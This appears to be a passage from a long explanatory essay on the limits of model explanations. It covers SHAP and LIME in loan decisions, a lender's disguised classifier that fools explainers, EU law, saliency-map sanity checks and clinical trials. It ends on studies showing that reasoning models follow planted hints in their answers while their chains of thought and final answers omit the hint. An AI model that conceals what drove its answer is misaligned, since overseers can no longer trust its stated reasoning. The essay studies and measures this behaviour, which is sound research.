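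The SHAP values in the loan example are informative by this definition if the applicant knows that the model has only four cells. For instance, they rule out a model that gives a score of 1 to everyone except her. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for any grid of cells known in advance. An explanation can therefore be informative without showing the applicant which change would help.

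For more complicated models, the results are worse:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how fast the score changes when each feature changes slightly | any differentiable function | the slopes have a known limit and change slowly |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the depth of the tree has a known limit |
| Anchor: a rule that covers the applicant, with the share of people under it who get the same decision | a decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | the depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
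| Counterfactual: one changed application with a different decision | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the depth has a known limit, or the score changes no faster than a known rate and the lender discloses the new score |

The proofs rely on places where a model can vary without changing the explanation. In the simplest case, the explanation is a gradient. A function can have any slope at the applicant's position and then change direction a tiny distance away, so the slope doesn't limit how the function behaves elsewhere.

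Although SHAP values take in averages over the whole population, with continuous features such as exact income they depend only on the overall average and on people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. Because these people are a vanishingly small part of the population, a tree of unlimited depth can score them in whatever way produces the required SHAP values and still give any pattern of scores to any finite list of other people. Günther and colleagues show that the same can happen with generalised additive models, in which each feature contributes separately to the total and SHAP recovers the contributions correctly.

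An anchor that holds for 99% of the people it covers fails for a similar reason. If the tree can be arbitrarily deep, any finite list of people the anchor covers might consist entirely of exceptions.

The table shows one remedy, which is to know that the model is simple or smooth. The other is to give the explanation a guarantee that covers a whole neighbourhood. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the same decision for everyone under its rule. A "strong" counterfactual gives the smallest change that would alter the decision, which guarantees that every smaller change would fail. A gradient becomes informative if the developer certifies that it varies only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant and that the model's slopes have a limit. Someone has to examine the model to establish any of these guarantees, and none of the ordinary methods does this.

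These theorems concern what an explanation guarantees to someone who knows very little about the model. They do not show that SHAP values are useless for a particular credit model. Training might tend to produce functions regular enough for the values to be a decent guide, but the recipient would need evidence of that regularity. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say how much information an explanation carries, or how smooth a model must be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

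They also consider the objection that a local explanation need only account for one decision. They reply that all the practical methods examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, so their explanations necessarily restrict what the model could be doing there. They doubt that anyone can formally judge the quality of isolated explanations. This is a sensible position for an auditor, who wants to know how the model behaves in general. A refused applicant may care about only one other case, her own application if she had a job. The score for that case would be extremely useful to her, although it might not reduce the complexity of *F* at all.

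### Will raising this feature raise the score?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines a question closer to the applicant's. Its theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and which treat a feature separately when the model does. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

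Suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the model's score rises or falls as income increases slightly. Let *a* be her chance of being right about a rising model, in the worst case, and *b* her chance of being right about a falling one, again in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The reason is that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that combines the two. The theorem assumes continuous inputs and a flexible type of model, such as a reasonably large neural network. The two-feature loan model is outside its scope, although the difficulty is similar.

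A worst case could be rare, so the researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on spreadsheet data, but all the methods performed close to random guessing on images.

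This is stronger evidence against using SHAP to advise applicants than the theorem alone, because these were ordinary trained networks. The failure comes from taking a negative SHAP value for income to mean that more income would help, not from an error in SHAP's calculation. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and observing the output. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a sufficiently smooth model responds to a watermark of ten pixels. A bank could easily run that many queries on a small credit model, but a refused applicant couldn't.

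SHAP does better on a test from Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They call an explanation method consistent if people who receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction, and they measure this as

probability that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *x*′ and *x* have the same explanation

Unlike LIME, SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two people with the same values must have the same output. But an explanation that only repeated the score would also pass this consistency test. Models A and B pass too, because the test compares people under one model, and the applicant's problem is that she doesn't know which model was used on her.

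Dasgupta and colleagues also test whether an explanation holds for the other people it applies to. They do not use this test on LIME and SHAP, because it is often unclear which other people those explanations apply to. This is clear for a scorecard, because its points are the same for everyone.

### A lender with something to hide

The example so far assumes an honest bank. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest lender could use a discriminatory model and still produce explanations that look harmless. For one demonstration, they used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men, and built a classifier that labelled applicants good or bad customers by gender alone.

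They then exploited the fact that LIME and SHAP work with altered copies, which often look unlike real applications. Using 90% of the data, they trained another program to distinguish real records from altered ones. The disguised classifier combined the parts:

- if the application looks real, decide by gender;
- if it looks like an altered copy, decide by the size of the loan rate relative to income.

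The model mostly used the first rule for real applicants and the second for the queries LIME and SHAP made. LIME ranked the loan rate as the most important feature for 91% of test applicants, and SHAP was fooled for 85%. On real applicants, the version designed to fool LIME always made the same decision as the original gender rule. The version designed to fool SHAP did so only 80% of the time, so the lender would have had to give up some of its discrimination to hide the rest from SHAP.

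The attack also works only if it recognises altered copies fairly accurately, and a disguise built for LIME did not work against SHAP. The discrimination remained in the decisions, so the attack only succeeds against someone who looks at explanations and never at outcomes. With the version built for LIME, a regulator holding a list of real applicants and their outcomes would have seen that gender determined every outcome.

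*SHLIME* (2025) attempts to stop this attack. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 method for developing models with harmless-looking explanations from the start, and a result from the same year showing that explanations are hard to audit after the event. Slack and colleagues' figures prove that a harmless-looking explanation from LIME or SHAP cannot, by itself, clear a lender of discrimination. However, the figures describe one old attack on default settings, so they do not measure how easily lenders could cheat today.

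### Counterfactuals and what one query can prove

A single query can check a counterfactual explanation. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a steady job, anyone with access to the model can change the steady-job input from "no" to "yes" and look at the score. The claim is false for model A but true for model B, so the query distinguishes the two models, which SHAP could not do.

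A query of this kind would also expose the hypothetical bank that refused people loans because of their address but told them the reason was their income. Whoever runs the query doesn't need to know how the model works, or even what kind of model it is.

But the query only confirms the model's decision for one imaginary applicant. Suppose the bank uses model B and truthfully tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had a job. If she then finds a job and also saves some money, the bank will refuse her again, even though its explanation was true. She also wouldn't have learned that savings alone would have been enough.

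Günther and colleagues call this a weak counterfactual. It shows that a different decision exists somewhere, and a sufficiently complex model can fit that one point and do anything elsewhere. A strong counterfactual, which also claims that no smaller change would work, is much more useful but takes more work to verify. Suppose a model uses 20 yes-or-no facts and the lender gives a strong counterfactual with three changes. Checking that the three changes work takes one query. Checking that no single change or pair of changes works takes another 210. With continuous features there are infinitely many smaller changes to try, so no number of queries is enough without some limit on how quickly the score can vary. Practical methods usually search nearby until they find a different decision, so they produce weak counterfactuals.

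The lender can also choose among true counterfactuals. If an applicant would have been approved either with £10,000 more income or with an address in another district, the letter can mention the income and leave out the address. Querying the model would confirm both counterfactuals. A checker can therefore use queries to detect a false statement, but will find an omitted factor only by thinking to test it.

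Even a successful check depends on the lender's cooperation. The test must use the model that made the original decision, and the invented application must go through the same process as real ones. A lender with a disguised classifier could treat invented and real applications differently. An applicant without access to the model must rely on a regulator, an auditor or a court to run the query.

### What the law asks for

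EU data protection law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that since a 2023 ruling, a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

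An Austrian case tested what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The same explanation could describe both model A and model B, since each treats its two facts equally.

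A court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency should disclose, and it appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should disclose at least the personal data it used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have compared the explanation with how the agency treated other people.

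The EU's highest court gave its interpretation in February 2025 in Case C-203/22. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have altered the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

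An unaudited explanation could meet this standard by luck. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be true, so a disguised classifier's explanation would breach the duty however clear it was. SHAP values alone would probably fall short even when correctly calculated, since they do not show how a change in the data would alter the result. A counterfactual does show this and is easy to verify, but it leaves out most of the procedure. The Court's summary doesn't require an independent audit, but the rule on trade secrets prevents a company from avoiding all outside scrutiny by claiming secrecy.

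Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when they are significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Since the right depends on a system being high-risk, loan applicants probably cannot count on it before December 2027.

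Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would be appropriate under the Act unless developers add guarantees about the model or the neighbourhood. That may be too strict a reading of Article 86. A person can learn the main elements of a decision without being able to infer how the model treats others, and a court might accept a short, true list of those elements. But the bank would still have to know that the list was true. Evidence that the refusal was reasonable would justify it without identifying the main elements of the decision.

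US law requires the lender to send a letter of reasons, which can be accurate without telling the applicant how to succeed next time. "No steady job" and "no savings" would be accurate reasons under both model A and model B. A SHAP ranking might therefore be good enough for the letter even where it would be bad advice. But if Slack and colleagues' disguised classifier had refused a real applicant because of her gender, a letter generated with LIME would probably have falsely given the loan rate as the reason. A lender that has never changed the listed factors and rerun the model has little evidence that its letters are any more accurate.

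## Heat maps shown to clinicians

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that influenced an image classifier. Unlike LIME and SHAP, many saliency maps need access to the model's internal calculations. A doctor might see a chest X-ray with part of the left lung coloured yellow, next to the model's estimate that the patient has pneumonia. The colours are meant to help her decide whether to believe the estimate.

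### From gradients to a heat map

An image classifier converts the brightness of every pixel into a score for each possible label. Let *S* be the score for pneumonia and *xᵢ* the brightness of pixel *i*. The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient,

∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*

which is how quickly the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. If raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2. A program finds the gradients of all the pixels in one pass, by working backwards through the network from the score. Maps often show only the size of each gradient, so a pixel that lowers the score can look as important as one that raises it.

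Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examined this method and several variants:

- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness.
- Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient between a blank image and the real one by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added.
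- Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients while working backwards through the network.
- Grad-CAM works with visual patterns instead of single pixels.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

Grad-CAM is common in medical research. It uses one of the network's late layers, which contains a set of grids. Each grid *Aᵏ* records where in the image the network has detected pattern *k*. Grad-CAM gives the pattern a weight *αₖ*, the average gradient of the score over that grid, and computes

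map = max(0, Σ *αₖ* *Aᵏ*)

Suppose a cloudy texture has a weight of 0.6 and a rib edge has a weight of −0.2. A region with 0.5 of the first pattern and 0.4 of the second gets 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.22, so the heat map highlights it. A region with only a strong rib edge gets a negative total, which the formula replaces with 0.

### Randomising the weights

To test heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. The resulting network can't recognise anything, so a map that depends on what the original had learned should change. They randomised Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, in 17 stages from the output towards the input, and compared the maps with the originals at each stage. They also tested smaller networks that classify images of clothing and handwritten digits.

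Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing almost the same maps for a trained network as for one whose weights were all random.

For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. The signs of the pixel scores lost any relation to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible through several stages. Four imaginary pixels show how this can happen:

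| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

If the map shows only sizes, both networks seem to rely on pixels 3 and 4. Pixel 1 has the largest gradient in the trained network, but it is black, so it can never appear on this kind of map. The shape of the image is visible in the map regardless of the network's weights.

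In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know about the shuffling. The researchers give the example of an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, which means it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

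The failing maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained this resemblance for a network with a single layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the network's units respond in the 3 × 3 patch around it. The same units respond throughout a uniform area, so the gradients there are equal, but different units respond at an edge, so the gradients change. Edges usually coincide with the object in the picture, so people easily mistake the highlighted edges for the network's reasons.

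The test can only rule methods out, because a program that used the weights to generate random colours would pass it even though its maps would explain nothing.

Later work questioned some of the failures too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images, because a correct map and a map of edges may look alike when a photograph contains one object. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object in trained networks and passed the modified test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised, although all the methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified responded to the randomisation.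 A hospital would therefore have to repeat the test on its own kind of image to learn much from it.

Researchers still use the test as a minimum check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new classifier, finds that randomising the weights changes the maps considerably, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which is not enough to support that conclusion. The 2021 criticisms have made the test harder to interpret, and no agreed test has replaced it.

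Other researchers tested whether seven methods highlight the right place on chest X-rays, and all seven located diseases less accurately than a radiologist did. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but it fell furthest behind the radiologist on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. As with the dog on the grass, the comparison couldn't establish whether the model or the map was at fault. One of the researchers, Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, concludes in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions.

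### A trial with a biased model

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each received nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

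According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, clinicians first diagnosed two cases without AI and were correct 73% of the time. The next six cases came with AI ratings, from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

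According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs.

The table gives the changes in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

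| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, heat maps may have added 1.5 points, but the intervals overlap heavily. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps lost 2.3 points less (the table's figures are rounded), but the difference was not statistically significant. Its interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no AI. Without explanations, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this.

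The researchers had built in the bias, so they knew what the model relied on, and the maps pointed towards it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice, because the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the illness. But to avoid the model's mistake, a clinician had to realise that colour over the collarbones meant the model wasn't using the lungs, and then disregard its rating. So a map can accurately show a model's mistake without stopping people from repeating it.

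The trial has limits. It was an online survey, the participants were younger than average, and they were not imaging specialists, who might have understood the maps better.

### Trials that found a benefit

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Every radiologist saw the same AI scores, and a randomly chosen group also saw heat maps. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct on images with and without lesions. Radiologists who saw heat maps scored 83.8% and the others scored 79.1%, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

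Both groups recognised 90.4% of the images with lesions, so the entire gain came from the 43 images without lesions. The figures imply that radiologists without heat maps raised false alarms on about 14 of these, and those with heat maps on about 10. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, higher than that of the radiologists without heat maps, although it recognised only 71.4% of the images with lesions.

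In the preprint, radiologists shown heat maps followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, up from 72.4%, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. The maps apparently made them more willing to agree with the AI in general, a worrying pattern that is consistent with Jabbour's result. This would explain the gain, because the AI was usually right.

Senoner and colleagues found a different pattern among 48 Siemens factory workers who inspected images of circuit boards. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, and workers overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% without maps. All the workers had a picture of a faultless board to compare against, which may have made it easy to check a highlighted spot. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion.

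The benefit is smaller or less certain in other medical trials. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

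*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 76 dermatologists each judged whether 16 skin images showed melanoma or harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% using AI without explanations and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They saw the same images twice, with explanations the second time, so familiarity might account for some of the gain. The explanations also differed from gradient maps. The researchers had trained the model on dermatologists' annotations so that it named recognised signs of melanoma and marked where they appeared.

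Several other positive results come from designs that cannot isolate the effect of an explanation, or that leave out the AI's mistakes. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they received a model's prediction and SHAP values together, so the prediction alone might have produced the gain. The model was a logistic regression, which people can in principle read without SHAP. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) also reports a benefit from correct advice. When advice is correct, an explanation would improve accuracy just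 by making people more likely to follow it.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of diagnosing genetic conditions from photographs of faces, participants found the AI and its saliency maps useful, especially when these agreed with their own reasoning, but the effect on their diagnoses was limited. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies, often with better performance. But three of those 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

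### Which benefits need a faithful map

Critics warned doctors about post-hoc explanations before most of these trials. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explaining how a model reached an output doesn't show that a doctor should accept it. In *Science* the same year, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen called such explanations "fool's gold" because they are rationalisations that only seem to provide understanding.

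Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to both groups in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*. They accept that the explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but claim that approximations can still give doctors a better working understanding of the model, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions. They point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often misdescribe how the experts reached their judgements.

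Working understanding, which Hatherley and colleagues call "functional understanding", is something like the ability to predict how changes in the input will affect the output. They cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations improved this ability. The clinical trials above measured diagnoses instead, so they don't directly support the claim that explanations help in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues found evidence against it for image classifiers, where attributions predicted the effects of such changes little better than chance. A heat map can provide this benefit only if it is faithful at least about which pixels matter.

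The claim about accuracy has the best support. Hatherley and colleagues rely mainly on Senoner and colleagues' trial, and its 4.7-point gain is real, though imprecisely measured. But they also quote the trial's general statement that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, which was true of the factory workers but not the radiologists, who were less likely to. Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on irrelevant features, but they do not discuss Jabbour's trial, in which the maps did reveal it and clinicians still followed the model.

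A heat map can help a radiologist be more accurate even if it isn't faithful to the model. If she looks at the area the map highlights and sees a lesion, she has learned something about the patient, whether or not the model used that area. A separate program for locating possible lesions might help her just as much. But to detect when a model is right for the wrong reasons, or wrong because of a hidden bias, she needs a faithful map, and she has to understand it and act on it.

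None of the trials measured whether explanations help doctors justify their decisions, which depends on what the doctors are justifying. A doctor can defend a diagnosis by pointing to a shadow on the lung that her colleagues can also see. The map may have helped her find the shadow, but it doesn't have to be faithful, because the evidence is in the X-ray. If she instead defends her trust in the model by saying that its output was based on the lung and not the bones, her defence is false unless the map is faithful.

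Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money wouldn't change his mind. Citing Babic and colleagues, they argue that such insincere justifications cannot reliably guide action. They therefore suggest combining explanations with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. This information could justify relying on a model even without a heat map, so it is weak support for the map.

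They also argue that critics hold AI to a higher standard, since human explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence too. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't justify using a method that fails the weight-randomisation test on the images in question. Guided backpropagation can produce similar maps for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing, whereas a radiologist who misremembers her reasoning still has her training.

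To reduce over-reliance, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. A hospital can test whether this works for a particular tool without settling whether the tool's heat maps are faithful. The test should include cases where the AI is wrong and compare doctors who see the maps with doctors who see only the AI's predictions.

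## Language models that follow a planted hint and do not say so

Jabbour's team knew what their biased pneumonia model relied on because they had built the bias into it themselves. Researchers can learn something similar about a language model, without retraining it, by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer, it helped cause the new answer, and researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

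### The hint test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to another option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The result is

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

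Researchers usually call this the faithfulness rate, though they disagree about whether it measures faithfulness.

Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest day, and the options are Earth, Saturn, Jupiter and Neptune. A model correctly answers Jupiter. The researchers then add that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is Saturn, and the model switches to Saturn. In its new chain of thought, the model writes that gas giants rotate quickly, that Saturn's day lasts less than 11 hours, and that the rotation visibly flattens the planet at its poles. All of this is true, but the model never mentions the professor, so the hint counts as unacknowledged. If hints like this change the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and the model acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 70 answers are excluded because nobody has shown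 that the hint affected them.

The third step is good evidence that the hint mattered, but not proof. Some answers change whenever the wording of a question changes, and a model that switched at random to one of the three other options would pick the hinted one a third of the time.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential early version of the test, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the options in their prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

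Those models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before every answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that acknowledged it. James Chua and Owain Evans found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training a model to reason at length therefore seems to make it acknowledge hints more often, although the two studies' rates for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 points.

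Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions, 300 from a broad exam set and 198 from a graduate-level science set. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints given in words changed the answer about a third of the time, which left 10,276 cases to examine. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

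| Model family | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 89.9% (V3.2-Speciale), 74.8% (R1) |
| OpenAI | 84.9% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| AI2 | 81.0% (OLMo-3.1-32B), 56.9% (OLMo-3-7B) |
| StepFun | 75.3% (Step-3.5-Flash) |
| MiniMax | 73.1% (M2.5) |
| Qwen | 68.3% (Qwen3.5-27B), 56.3% (QwQ-32B) |
| Baidu | 62.8% (ERNIE-4.5-21B) |
| NVIDIA | 60.9% (Nemotron-Nano-9B) |
| ByteDance | 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) |

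The overall rate of mentioning the hint was 69.7%, much higher than in Chen's study, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and so easier to mention. Young concludes that a model's family and training predict its rate better than its size does. Size predicted very little, but family isn't much of a guide either, since the two AI2 models differ by 24 points and the two DeepSeek models by 15. The twelve models also differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which kind of training is responsible for the differences in rate.

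The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen an option in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when it was an answer that someone had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single rate for a model is therefore a poor predictor of how it will treat a different kind of hint.

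Most users read only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. The answers may also omit the hint simply because the prompt asked for only one option, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning.

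### The rate depends on who reads the text

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as a statement that the professor suggested an answer, and gave a rate of 74.4%. The second accepted every match from the first and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer depended on the hint and gave a rate of 69.7%.

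The gap between the second and third classifiers is 12.9 points overall, but it varies greatly between hints:

| Hint | Cases | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose it before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
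| Someone got it through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor hint, where chains of thought often mention the professor and then present the same answer as independently reached. The pattern search accepts these because they mention the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 tends to reject them because they don't give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Of the professor cases, 883 passed with the second classifier and failed with the third, and only two did the reverse.

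Young considers both readings defensible, and the choice between them depends on the reader's purpose. The mention is enough to warn a reader that an outside opinion was present. But a reader who wants to know why the model answered "Saturn" would probably be misled by a claim of independent analysis, because the model had answered "Jupiter" before the professor's opinion was added.

The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the second classifier and seventh with the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. No people labelled the cases, so we don't know which classifier is closer to human judgement. Rates for DeepSeek-R1 have been 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8%, depending on the study and classifier. The studies also used different hints and model versions, so comparing rates between papers is unsafe.

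### Omission and falsehood

Barez and colleagues conclude from the hint experiments and related work that a chain of thought is not by itself an explanation of the model. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought (244 of 1,000) present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers. They say a faithful chain of thought must follow sound standards of reasoning, affect the answer, and state all the relevant causes. The first requirement is odd, because a chain of thought that accurately recorded bad reasoning would fail it.

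The requirement that matters for hints is that a chain of thought disclose the causes of the answer. Barez and colleagues think chains of thought will often fail to do this because a language model can work on a problem in several ways at once, while the text can only describe one sequence of steps. For example, a model asked for the square root of 144 may simultaneously recall the answer, calculate it and match it to similar problems.

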